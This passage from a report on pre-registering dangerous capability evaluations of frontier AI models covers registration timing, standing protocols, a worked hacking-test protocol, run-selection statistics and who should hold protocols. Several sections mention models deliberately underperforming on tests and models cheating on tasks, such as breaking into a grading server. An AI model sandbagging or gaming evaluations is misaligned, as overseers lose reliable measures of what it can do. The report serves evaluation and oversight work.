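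The last option is to register **before an outside evaluator gets access**. The developer already knows a lot about the model by then, but the evaluator does not, which corresponds to the third of the Center's categories. This moment is easier to establish than the others because two organisations know when the developer switched on the evaluator's account. Registering then prevents the evaluator from fitting the analysis to the model's behaviour, but the developer can still use what it knows to choose the evaluator or steer it towards certain tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. xAI reported that the outside tests of Grok 4 finished before it deployed the model widely among its staff. The evaluator has to commit to a plan before seeing how the model behaves in its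 harness, and may lose part of its access period to a set-up that does not work.

A developer could also fix the protocol in stages. It could register the question and threshold before building the test, add the tasks and scoring rules after a pilot on an older model, and set the prompts and computing budget just before the final run. Each addition would need its own date.

### Registering for the next model

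Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to rule out a private preview. They are concerned with researchers who use language models to label data, for example to sort thousands of documents into categories, and then run statistics on the labels. Such a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion, a form of "p-hacking". Their protocol has four steps:

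1. Settle the procedure on current models.
2. Register it, together with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for a company to release the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the eligible model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and saying what happens if a company launches a new family.

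They tested the protocol on two tasks for which they knew the true answer. In one, a model had to classify each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI tools of this kind were widely available, so they took the true share of AI-written reviews to be 0%. In the other, the model was given a record of what a person ate on two consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories. The second day should have been lower in about 50% of the 100 pairs, because nobody had tried to change what these people ate.

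Thomas and colleagues then tried to make models produce false findings, using 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the examples, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. One prompt suggested that polished or generic wording could be a sign of AI. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

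Their main measure is the **mitigation rate**, the share of false findings on one model that the same configuration did not reproduce on the next model released. They counted only cases where a later model was available to test, and if the next model gave no valid output, they used the one after it. For example, a prompt that described AI detection as promising led GPT-5.4 to label 4% of the reviews as AI-written. On Grok 4.20, the next model, the figure was 2%, so the protocol would have blocked that false finding.

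| Task | False findings on one model | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |

These figures cover 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most of the evidence is retrospective, because 14 of the models were already out when Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026. The confirmatory run used Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days after they registered. Of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model, only a high randomness setting on the food task also worked on Grok 4.20.

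A small caveat to that result is that GPT-5.4, the model before Grok 4.20, came out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say that it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, although the seven manipulations are the ones that worked on GPT-5.4. Their published scores suggest that using GPT-5.4 did not make their result look stronger. Five manipulations had worked on GPT-5.3 Chat, the most recent model before GPT-5.4, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

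Waiting for a newer model would not give a researcher the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration were still open to at least one manipulation. On Grok 4.20, two configurations produced false findings on the reviews and three on the food diaries, so a researcher who had waited without committing to a configuration could have found one that produced a false finding.

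Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who chooses the configuration strategically, picking either the one with the highest score on the current model or the one that has produced false findings most often so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or above overall and at 50% or above within each company's models, though some of these groups were very small. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When they planted differences in the food data, a run with the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run with the same model. The main drawback is the wait, which had a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5.

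Chance may account for much of the food result. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A configuration that reached 53% by luck would therefore fail to do so again about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% in the study. The comparison is rough because every model judged the same 100 pairs. The protocol still blocks lucky false findings, but the food result is weak evidence that manipulations are specific to one model, because a repeat with the same model on fresh data might have blocked nearly as many.

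### What a developer could use in place of the next model

The study applies to tests of frontier models only by analogy. Its researchers use a model to measure the share of AI-written reviews, and the true share does not depend on which model they use. A dangerous capability evaluation measures the model itself. A developer cannot find out whether this year's model can break into networks by testing next year's, so it needs something else that did not exist, or that nobody had seen, when it registered the protocol.

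A developer could fix the protocol before the next checkpoint of the same model. A researcher waiting for xAI to release a model cannot control the date, but a developer decides when to save a checkpoint and which one to test. The registered rule should therefore name an event that the company cannot easily move, such as the first checkpoint it submits for release approval.

Protection would probably also be weaker than in the study, because checkpoints of one model share most of their training. Even separate models from one company can share a weakness. When Thomas and colleagues put ten reviews into a single prompt at the standard settings, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all reached the 3% mark, although Anthropic released them over nearly three months.

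Fresh tasks seem to be a better substitute. The developer would register the procedure and threshold, and an outside body would then supply 40 networks on which nobody had run any version of the model. The developer might still have a good idea of the likely score, but it could not have picked the networks to suit the model. This resembles the Center for Open Science's advice to hold back part of a dataset for the confirmatory analysis. This method needs new tasks for each test, which is expensive when one task can take a human expert many hours.

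Neither substitute deals with weak elicitation. The manipulations in the study often depended on quirks of a particular model, so they often failed on the next one. By contrast, a time limit that is too short or a harness that discards the model's notes will tend to lower the score of every checkpoint on every network. If a developer registers such a set-up, the confirmatory run will produce the same low score, which will then look more trustworthy than it is. Someone has to judge whether the elicitation is strong enough before the developer commits to it.

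### Short access and standing protocols

Outside evaluators often have too little time to settle these questions after they receive a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access periods ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

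The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results.

The Future of Life Institute collected the longest continuous access that several developers had given any outside evaluator before release:

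| Developer | Longest access before release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI | More than 5 weeks |

xAI's answer conflicts with the impression of Charnock and colleagues that no frontier company had gone beyond 20 business days. They relied on public information, while xAI answered a survey and did not name its evaluators, so an outsider can't easily settle the matter.

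Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. Longer access requires more staff time from the developer and may delay the release. The model may also change during a long test, so that the evaluator reports on a different version from the one the public receives.

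Pre-registration could use up scarce access time if the evaluator has to spend the first two days of a five-day window writing a protocol. The evaluator can avoid this with a **standing protocol**, one registered plan that fixes the question, tasks, scoring and thresholds for a whole series of models. Before first querying each new model, the evaluator adds a short dated note giving the model's version and the access dates. An evaluator with five days could then follow a plan it made months earlier, using the first two days to adjust its prompts on ten of the 40 networks, the next two to run the final test on the other 30, and the last to rerun attempts that crashed.

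The nearest precedent comes from forecasting research. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted formulas that predict a model's performance on difficult tasks from its scores on simple benchmarks. They had already checked the formulas by fitting them to weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones. But the stronger models existed when they chose their method, so they could have unintentionally tailored the method to those models. In May 2024 they therefore published the formulas as predictions for future models and promised to report back after four months. By 1 September they had 20 new models to check, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and found that the predictions held up well.

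This shows that researchers can apply one fixed plan to successive models, but Ruan and colleagues had an easier job than a safety evaluator because they used standard benchmarks and no model's release depended on their results.

A standing protocol for dangerous capabilities would also go out of date. The code in *AI Act Documents* requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to test the model with the tools it is expected to have in use. A year-old harness could fail both requirements and understate what a new model can do. The evaluator could instead fix the amount of effort, for example two engineers for two days and a stated computing budget, and leave the prompts open until the final run. The code also expects evaluation teams to have the engineering support to find and correct bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. When the developer hopes for a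 low score, these repairs work against its interest, so a standing protocol can permit them fairly freely, but it needs stricter rules for repairs that lower the score.

A developer that knows the standing test could also run its tasks on every checkpoint and keep training until the model falls below the threshold, perhaps without making the model any less capable on other networks. The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the method but replacing some of the tasks each time. It will also have to revise the protocol as models improve and old tasks become too easy. Each revision should apply only to models the evaluator has not yet accessed, since otherwise the evaluator could rewrite the plan to suit a model it has already seen.

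## What the registered protocol contains

No standard form exists for registering a test of a frontier model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". But two templates from a related kind of research cover much of what a developer needs. Vaccaro's is for behavioural experiments on AI agents. Thomas and colleagues took the eight-field short form on AsPredicted, a website for registering studies, and worked out what researchers who use a language model should enter in each field. The right-hand column lists the further entries that a dangerous capability evaluation needs.

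| AsPredicted field | What Thomas and colleagues want in it | What a dangerous capability evaluation also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data collected yet? | "No", because the model that counts is not out yet | Scores from pilots and earlier checkpoints |
| 2. Hypothesis | The expected effect, and a rule for choosing the model | The threat, and which safeguards are on |
| 3. Dependent variable | A formula computed over valid outputs, with a definition of "valid" | How refusals and cheating enter the formula |
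| 4. Conditions | Full prompts, sampling settings, and one item or several per prompt | Tools, harness and the budget for elicitation |
| 5. Analyses | The statistical tests and how to interpret them | The threshold, and the action that follows |
| 6. Exclusions | What to do with invalid outputs, and when to abandon a model | A rule for a model the developer cannot abandon |
| 7. Sample size | The number of items, and the dataset and its version | The number of runs, and which one counts |
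| 8. Other | Follow-up models, and what to do if a company adds or withdraws a model family | The date of publication |

The first field, on whether any data have already been collected, can be difficult for developers. *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, a copy of the form for the Center for Open Science's platform OSF, marks "yes" as a discouraged answer. A developer that has tried earlier checkpoints on similar tasks should still answer "yes" and explain what it saw.

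That explanation fits better in Vaccaro's record of pilot work. Her example is a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. This is often legitimate, but the researcher may have kept that prompt because it produced the expected pattern. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the developer hopes for a low score. The developer should therefore list the prompts it discarded and their scores, so that readers can see whether any scored higher than the one it kept.

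To see how the fields work, suppose a developer plans to test a new model on 100 hacking tasks. In each task, the model has to find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. If the model solves 40 or more, the developer will hold back the release.

### Question and threat

The developer has to say who might use the model to do harm, what that person could already do without it, and how the 100 tasks relate to the harm, because "Can the model hack?" is too vague a question to register.

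Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* what that last step requires. Evaluators rarely test the dangerous act itself, so they use safer or simpler proxy tasks. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the dangerous act. If all 100 tasks concern flaws in web software, a model that solves only 20 of them might still get into a company's systems by writing a convincing email to an employee.

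Stating in the protocol what a low score would and would not rule out prevents the developer from overstating what a low score shows or playing down a high one. Without that statement, the developer could claim after a score of 20 that the model poses little risk to company networks, or dismiss a score of 45 on the grounds that the tasks were only textbook exercises.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish assumptions like these and justify them to outside experts. They doubt that anyone can currently justify some of them, especially when the concern is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might succeed in a way that no human would think to test. Registration lets critics find the assumption behind a proxy, though it can't fix a bad one.

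### Model version and safeguards

Vaccaro asks for the model's exact identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", because a product name like "GPT-4" is not enough to identify it. For a model accessed over the internet, she also wants the date of access, since the provider may change the model's behavior without changing its name. For a model that anyone can download, she wants a hash of the file (a short string computed from the file, which changes if the file changes). If the final version does not exist yet, the developer can register the rule for choosing it.

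The developer also needs a rule for model changes during the test. If somebody updates the model after 60 of the 100 tasks, the score combines results from two models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who label text with language models, includes such a rule in its pre-registration checklist. Researchers decide beforehand when a version change will make them pause, investigate and score the work again. For the hacking test, the rule could be to restart from the first task if the version changes.

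The safeguards in place during testing matter as much as the model version. A company may train a model to refuse harmful requests, add filters that block them, and monitor for suspicious accounts. If the model solves only ten hacking tasks with these safeguards on, it may lack the skill, or it may be skilled but have refused most of the tasks. Barnett and Thiergart note that a fair test of misuse may require giving evaluators a version without safety training and permission to train it further, even though the public gets only monitored access.

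If the protocol doesn't name the safeguards, a developer can run the test with and without them and present the lower score as a measure of ability. Both measurements are useful, because the one without safeguards shows what the model can do if a safeguard fails or somebody steals the model, and the one with them shows what an ordinary user could get from it. The protocol needs a separate entry for each, and the developer has to say which one it will use to decide on release.

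### Tasks and scoring

The protocol should list every task or identify a fixed version of a dataset, so that nobody can later drop tasks with inconvenient results. It should also describe the scoring rule in enough detail that someone else would reach the same score.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an unusually strict example, a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were all unsettled as of August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then compares the model's work with a trusted copy of the conjecture and rejects a proof that addresses a slightly different statement or assumes its own conclusion. The model can tamper with the software in its workspace, but this doesn't help it, because only the text of the proof leaves that workspace.

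Even here, the count depends on whether related conjectures are counted separately. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the famous problem of how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is probably 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility has its own conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a model could score three points for a single discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose this, and a registered protocol should likewise disclose any tasks whose results depend on one another.

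The hidden codes make the hacking tasks almost as easy to mark. Written answers are harder to mark, and evaluators often use other AI models as judges. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) registered a test in which three frontier models had to work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds. Two AI judges marked every answer, and a person settled the verdict when the judges disagreed on more than 25% of a round. Judges that were reliable in one world were not necessarily reliable in another, so developers can't assume that a judge will be reliable on their tasks because it was reliable on someone else's. Vaccaro's template covers this with entries for the judge's exact version, its prompt, and a procedure for when judges disagree or refuse to answer.

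### Elicitation

Vaccaro asks for every prompt word for word, including the hidden instructions and any worked examples, because small changes in wording can change how a model behaves. This makes sense for her experiments, where the prompt is part of what the researcher is studying and changing it would create a different experiment.

For a dangerous capability evaluation, the same rule could do harm. Testers find good elicitation methods by trying things, so they can't know which prompts and tools will suit a model before they have access to it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that identifying dangerous capabilities means testing a model at the upper limit of its abilities. A set-up a developer fixes in advance could fall well short of that limit, as the original ARC-AGI-3 harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

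This is the most serious objection to pre-registering such tests, and it is valid if the prompts are fixed. But as with a standing protocol, the developer can leave the prompts open and register a budget, a stopping rule and the result that will count. In the hacking test, three engineers might get ten working days and $60,000 of computing to improve the prompts, tools and harness, using 30 practice tasks that are not among the 100. They then lock the set-up, start the counted runs, and publish the prompts with the results.

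Each of the three entries prevents a different way of getting a low score. If the protocol sets no budget, the team can stop after an afternoon. A stopping rule keeps the team from quitting on the day the score suits it best. A fixed number of days is safer than a rule such as "stop when five changes in a row bring no improvement", which the team can satisfy by making five changes that are unlikely to help. If the protocol doesn't say which result counts, the team can find an excellent set-up on day eight and report the result from day two.

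### A fixed budget in practice

The mathematical benchmark, for example, sets a fixed budget. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends when the model settles the conjecture or has used $300 or 72 hours. Within those limits it can plan freely, write programs, search an offline library of mathematical papers, and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models tested settled none.

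Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's score as 3% (two of 68) in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It presents the extra results separately and warns that they are not a score. It could separate the two because it had a rule for which attempt counts.

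In a dangerous capability evaluation, the three extra solutions might matter more than the score, since they show what somebody with more money could get. A developer should therefore base the budget on what a plausible attacker could spend. It could also register a second test with a larger budget. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A score of two at $300 per problem allowed a fair comparison between models, but it poorly predicted how many problems would still be open two months later.

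The run also had a fault that any developer who sets a budget in dollars could repeat. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software metered spending at an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that cost less than $300, which removed a third solution that had cost $405. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because the model could see its remaining budget as it worked. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $140 still available, so it may have paced itself differently.

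The correction seems fair for a benchmark. But in a safety test with a threshold of three, the same correction, made after the results were known, would have moved the model across the threshold. A developer should register the unit it will use to measure the budget, such as a number of tokens or a dated price list, and say what happens if the measurement turns out to be wrong. The benchmark page now has a rule for models whose prices are not yet public.

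Epoch AI published the rules on 1 September 2026 in the same announcement as the first results, which cover five models. The announcement cites no earlier version of the rules, so readers have to take Epoch AI's word that it chose the limits before testing those models. They can check this for any model it tests later under the same rules.

### What a budget cannot guarantee

A developer that hopes for a low score could still waste the ten days by assigning its least experienced engineers, or by letting them spend a week on an approach that never looked promising. One partial remedy is for the registered protocol to require the team to at least include the best set-up from the previous model's test and confirm that the previous model still gets its old score in the new harness. Another is to give the work to an outside group that gains from a high score. The developer should also publish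 a log of every set-up the team tried.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a harder problem: a model might deliberately underperform. No budget reliably solves this, and they say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming that a test has drawn out everything a model could do on its own. A low score from a well-registered test therefore supports only the claim that a named team, with a stated budget, could not get the model to do better.

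### The number of runs and which one counts

AI models give different answers on different occasions, so a developer will usually run a test more than once. Unless the developer fixes the number of runs and says which will count, it can choose among the results afterwards. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of an AI system that does its own research, registered five numbered runs in advance and excluded the pilot. It also committed to reporting every run for which the start message had been sent, and to not excluding or repeating any run after its result was seen. Without the rule about the start message, a tester could stop a run that was going the wrong way and say that it never finished.

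The hacking test shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the model has a 45% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, independently of the others. It will solve 45 on average, which is above the threshold of 40, so the developer ought to hold it back. But the number will vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5.

The chance of solving exactly *k* tasks is C(100, *k*) × 0.45^*k* × 0.55^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks out of 100. Summing this for *k* from 0 to 39 gives about 0.134. If the developer names one run in advance, the model falls below the threshold by luck about 13% of the time.

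Now suppose the developer makes four independent runs and reports the lowest. The model is held back only if all four runs reach 40:

- chance that one run reaches 40: 1 − 0.134 = 0.866
- chance that all four do: 0.866⁴ ≈ 0.562
- chance that the lowest falls below 40: 1 − 0.562 ≈ 0.438

The developer has raised its chance of a convenient result from 13% to 44% by making four runs instead of one, even though every number it reports is genuine.

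If the highest run counts, the model passes only if all four runs fall below 40. The chance of that is 0.134⁴, or about 1 in 3,000. This rule also produces more false alarms. A weaker model with a true success rate of 35% should pass, but one of its four runs will often reach 40 by chance.

| Result that counts | True rate 45%: model wrongly passes | True rate 35%: model wrongly held back |
|---|---|---|
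| One named run | 13% | 17% |
| Lowest of four | 44% | 0.1% |
| Average of four | 2% | 2% |
| Highest of four | 0.03% | 53% |

The average makes the fewest mistakes overall, and a developer could reasonably register it where a false alarm would have serious consequences. One reason to register the highest run instead is that wrongly releasing a model may be impossible to undo, while wrongly holding one back leads to a delay and a closer look. An attacker can also try several times and keep the best attempt. Using the highest run also means a developer can't improve its chances by running the test again.

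The protocol still has to fix the number of runs. With ten runs instead of four, the weaker model would reach the threshold about 85% of the time. "Best of four" is also ambiguous. The highest-scoring of four runs by the 45% model would solve about 50 tasks on average, but counting every task the model solved in at least one of the four runs would give a total of about 91.

Real runs probably vary less than these figures imply, because a model tends to succeed at the same tasks each time. In the mathematical benchmark, Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but failed to settle 56 others in two to five attempts each. If a model always solved the same 45 tasks, it would score 45 on every run, and it wouldn't matter which run the developer reported. But nobody knows how much a new model's results vary until they have run it several times, so the protocol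 has to set the rule for reporting runs before the first one.

### Refusals, crashes and cheating

Some attempts end in neither success nor failure. Suppose the model refuses 60 of the 100 tasks and solves 20 of the other 40. It scores 20% if all tasks count and 50% if only the tasks it didn't refuse count, so whether it reaches the 40% threshold depends on how refusals are counted.

Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid output once with the same settings and dropped it if the second output was also invalid. If more than half of a model's outputs were invalid, they excluded the model. A developer can't exclude the model it is about to release. If it excluded refusals and the model refused most of the tasks, it should record the result as "no valid test", not as a pass. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would be better.

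The protocol needs a rule for crashes that someone can apply without looking at the score. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded extra attempts that infrastructure failures had cut short, which is sensible as long as the tester can't decide case by case what counts as an infrastructure failure. The protocol for the hacking test could list the error messages that permit a restart. Any other crash, including one the model caused, would count as part of the attempt.

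The scoring software can also fail, and the failure may go unnoticed. In the first pilot for *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how well instructions survive when AI agents hand work to one another, the scoring program could not read any verdicts from the AI model that was checking the work. An improved program read all 58 from the saved outputs. The researchers' plan included a check for this kind of failure, so they caught it, recorded the change and ran the pilot again. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the same fault might look like a score of zero, which is the result the developer hopes for. The protocol should require the team to keep all outputs, and to repair the scoring program and rescore everything if the share of unreadable answers exceeds a limit set in the protocol.

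Cheating, which had a large effect on METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, is the hardest of these to write a rule for, especially in hacking tests, where the cheating may itself be hacking. If the model gets the hidden code by breaking into the server that marks the test, scoring this as a failure hides the ability the developer wanted to measure. But if it finds the code in a file that somebody forgot to delete, it has shown little of that ability.

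When a model cheats on a task, one workable rule is to repair the task, let the model try again under the same limits, and count the second attempt. If the team can't repair the task in time, or the model cheats again, a cautious protocol would count the task as solved. The developer should report how many tasks this affected and what the score would have been if those tasks had counted as failures.

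### Primary outcome, threshold and decision rule

Zhang's study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of primary outcome. In the most difficult of the invented worlds, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. Zhang had defined a pass as succeeding at every required stage, and the three models passed 0 of 15 trials. Somebody who chose the outcome after seeing the results could have made them sound like a success by reporting how rarely the models got the direction wrong.

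The primary outcome for the hacking test is the number of tasks solved, out of 100, in the highest-scoring of four runs, with refusals counted as failures. "The number of tasks solved" alone would be incomplete. Any other measure, such as the average time per task or the score on the ten hardest tasks, is secondary.

The threshold then has to refer to that exact number, and the developer should explain how it chose the threshold, since no statistical convention determines the right value. Thomas and colleagues set the 53% mark in their food study to catch small shifts, although a conventional significance test with 100 items would have required 59%. A developer faces the same decision with more at stake. If missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower than the level at which the developer would be confident of danger. In the hacking test, the developer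 might have found that security professionals who break into company networks for a living solve about 50 of the tasks, and set the threshold at 40 to leave a margin.

The decision rule specifies the action, the person responsible, the time limit, and what happens if the test is invalid. A developer with several tests for one danger also needs a rule for combining their results, such as the "3 of 5" rule in STREAM's invented example.

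### Planned analysis

If the decision depends on a simple count, the analysis can be short, but the developer still has to say how it will express uncertainty. Suppose one run gives 43 out of 100. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 33 to 53, which includes the threshold. A developer that has not said whether it will base the decision on the count or the interval can declare the result inconclusive. In the hacking test, the decision is based on the count, and the interval is only for information.

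There is also more than one kind of uncertainty. Running the same 100 tasks again would give a slightly different score, and so would writing 100 new tasks of the same kind. The variation between sets of tasks is often larger, and it matters more if the developer wants to draw conclusions about hacking in general. NIST used results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks to test statistical models that separate such sources of variation and estimate each item's difficulty. It found that these statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. They also involve more choices, so a developer that uses one should register the formula and preferably the code.

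Vaccaro adds a rule for robustness checks, where researchers repeat a test under different conditions to see if the result holds. Researchers should list all the conditions beforehand and report the results for all of them afterwards. Results from three models named in advance are better evidence than results from the three that worked out of six tried. She also suggests that researchers can register a set of prompts and settings together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case, which in a dangerous capability evaluation is the highest score.

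### Publication date

An evaluator can follow every other part of its plan and still not publish an unwelcome result. Thomas and colleagues include no field for a publication date. Carro and colleagues include a timeline and a list of expected outputs in the project plan for PREP-Eval. A developer could turn these into a commitment to publish.

The publication date should be the day the model is released or a fixed date, such as 30 June, whichever comes first. If it depended only on the release, a developer that cancelled a release after a bad result would never have to publish. If some details are too dangerous to print, the developer can still publish the score, the threshold and the decision on that date.

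### The hacking test, filled in

The protocol below is invented, including the pilot results. It would need attachments for the task list, the scoring code and the discarded prompts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and threat | Can the model give a criminal with basic programming skills the ability to exploit flaws in web software? A low score does not rule out attacks that rely on deceiving people. |
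| Model version | The first checkpoint that the company submits for release approval. If the version changes during a run, restart the run. |
| Safeguards | Version without refusal training; filters off. A separate protocol covers the model with all safeguards on. |
| Earlier results | Last year's model solved 24 of the 100 tasks. The team tried 14 prompts on it and attaches all of them with their scores. Nobody has run the new model on these tasks. |
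| Tasks and scoring | 100 tasks, version 1.2 of the attached list. A task is solved when the model submits the correct hidden code. |
| Elicitation | Three engineers, ten working days and $60,000 of computing, on 30 separate practice tasks. Prompts, tools and harness stay open until the end of day ten. The team first confirms that last year's model still solves at least 20 of the 100 tasks in the new harness. |
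| Limit per attempt | 12 hours or 20 million tokens, whichever comes first. |
| Number of runs | Four. Every run counts from the moment it starts, and nobody repeats a run after seeing its score. |
| Refusals | Count as failures. If the model refuses more than 10 tasks in any run, the test is invalid. |
| Crashes | Restart the task once if the log shows an error on the attached list. Otherwise the attempt stands. |
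| Unreadable answers | If there are more than 5 in a run, repair the scoring program and rescore the saved outputs of all four runs. |
| Cheating | Repair the task and let the model try again under the same limits. If repair is impossible or the model cheats again, count the task as solved. Report the number of such tasks. |
| Primary outcome | Tasks solved in the highest-scoring of the four runs. |
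| Threshold | 40. Security professionals solve about 50. |
| Decision rule | At 40 or more, the head of security holds back the release until an outside evaluator has tested additional safeguards. An invalid test has the same consequence. |
| Planned analysis | Compare the primary outcome with 40. Report all four scores, their average and a 95% interval for each. Label everything else exploratory. |
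| Publication | The day of release or 30 June 2027, whichever comes first, even if the company cancels the release. |

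## Where to lodge the protocol

The custodian of the hacking test's protocol has to record when the protocol arrived and keep a copy that the developer can't alter. Ideally it would also notice if no result had been published by 30 June 2027, though most available custodians don't.

### Public registries

The Open Science Framework (OSF) freezes a registration on submission. Anyone can read a public registration, and earlier versions stay visible after an update, so readers can detect changes. If the researcher withdraws the registration, OSF keeps a page showing its title and contributors. OSF is weaker at catching missing results because it has no staff who chase them. If the developer of the hacking test never publishes a score, an outsider has to remember that it promised one.

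AsPredicted also fixes the text once the authors approve it, but it keeps the entry private until one of them makes it public, and they may never do so. A developer could therefore privately register three versions of the hacking test with thresholds of 30, 40 and 50, run the model, and make public only a version that the model passed. The date and plan would be genuine, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that two other plans existed. So an AsPredicted entry is good evidence only if the developer makes it public before the test starts.

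OSF instead lets a researcher keep a registration private for up to four years, after which it opens automatically. The trick with three thresholds would then come to light, but perhaps only in 2031, when the developer may have replaced the model several times. A developer that wants a delay should set the opening date no later than its promised publication date. Until the registration opens, the public generally can't see that the test exists. Delayed release also doesn't suit a biological weapons test, because its instructions may be as dangerous in four years as they are now.

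### Government institutes

A government institute can hold material that nobody should publish, and its staff know enough to object if the elicitation looks weak. The obvious candidates are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither appears to have a public procedure for lodging a protocol, so each developer would have to arrange it privately. The institute would notice if the final report departed from the plan. If no report appeared, it could ask the developer why, but the public would find out only if the institute was willing and able to tell them.

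The US institute is in a poor position to do that at present. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has since stopped publishing its research. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings, and a custodian's statements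 are hard to trust if someone else controls them.

AISI has more resources, but it depends on the goodwill of American companies. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of reporting by *Politico*, describes a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from AISI until the US government has tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, although AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI could still act as a custodian, because it can hold a protocol for a model it has never had access to. But if it publicly accuses a developer of moving a threshold, it may find it harder to get early access to that developer's next model. A custodian that does no testing would not face this conflict.

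### Other third parties

A university, an auditor or a nonprofit evaluator could also hold the protocol. Several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that signatories commit to having an outside auditor or evaluator check whether their safety controls work. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. An auditor already working inside a company could easily keep dated copies of the company's test plans, but this isn't among the accord's commitments.

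The developer usually chooses the third-party custodian and may also pay it. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations. The deposit agreement therefore has to protect the custodian. It should let the custodian publish, without the developer's approval, the title of the test, the date of deposit, whether the report is overdue and whether it matches the plan. These powers should survive if the developer ends the contract. METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol gave the company a right of approval, which a custodian's agreement should not do.

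An evaluator shouldn't hold the only dated copy of its own protocol. If METR designs a test and holds that copy, outsiders are no better protected against changes than if the developer held it. METR could lodge its plan with a university, for example, and hold plans for tests that other people run.

| Custodian | Who can read the protocol | Who can detect a change | If results never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
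| Public registry | Everyone | Everyone | Anyone can see that they are missing, but the registry doesn't pursue them |
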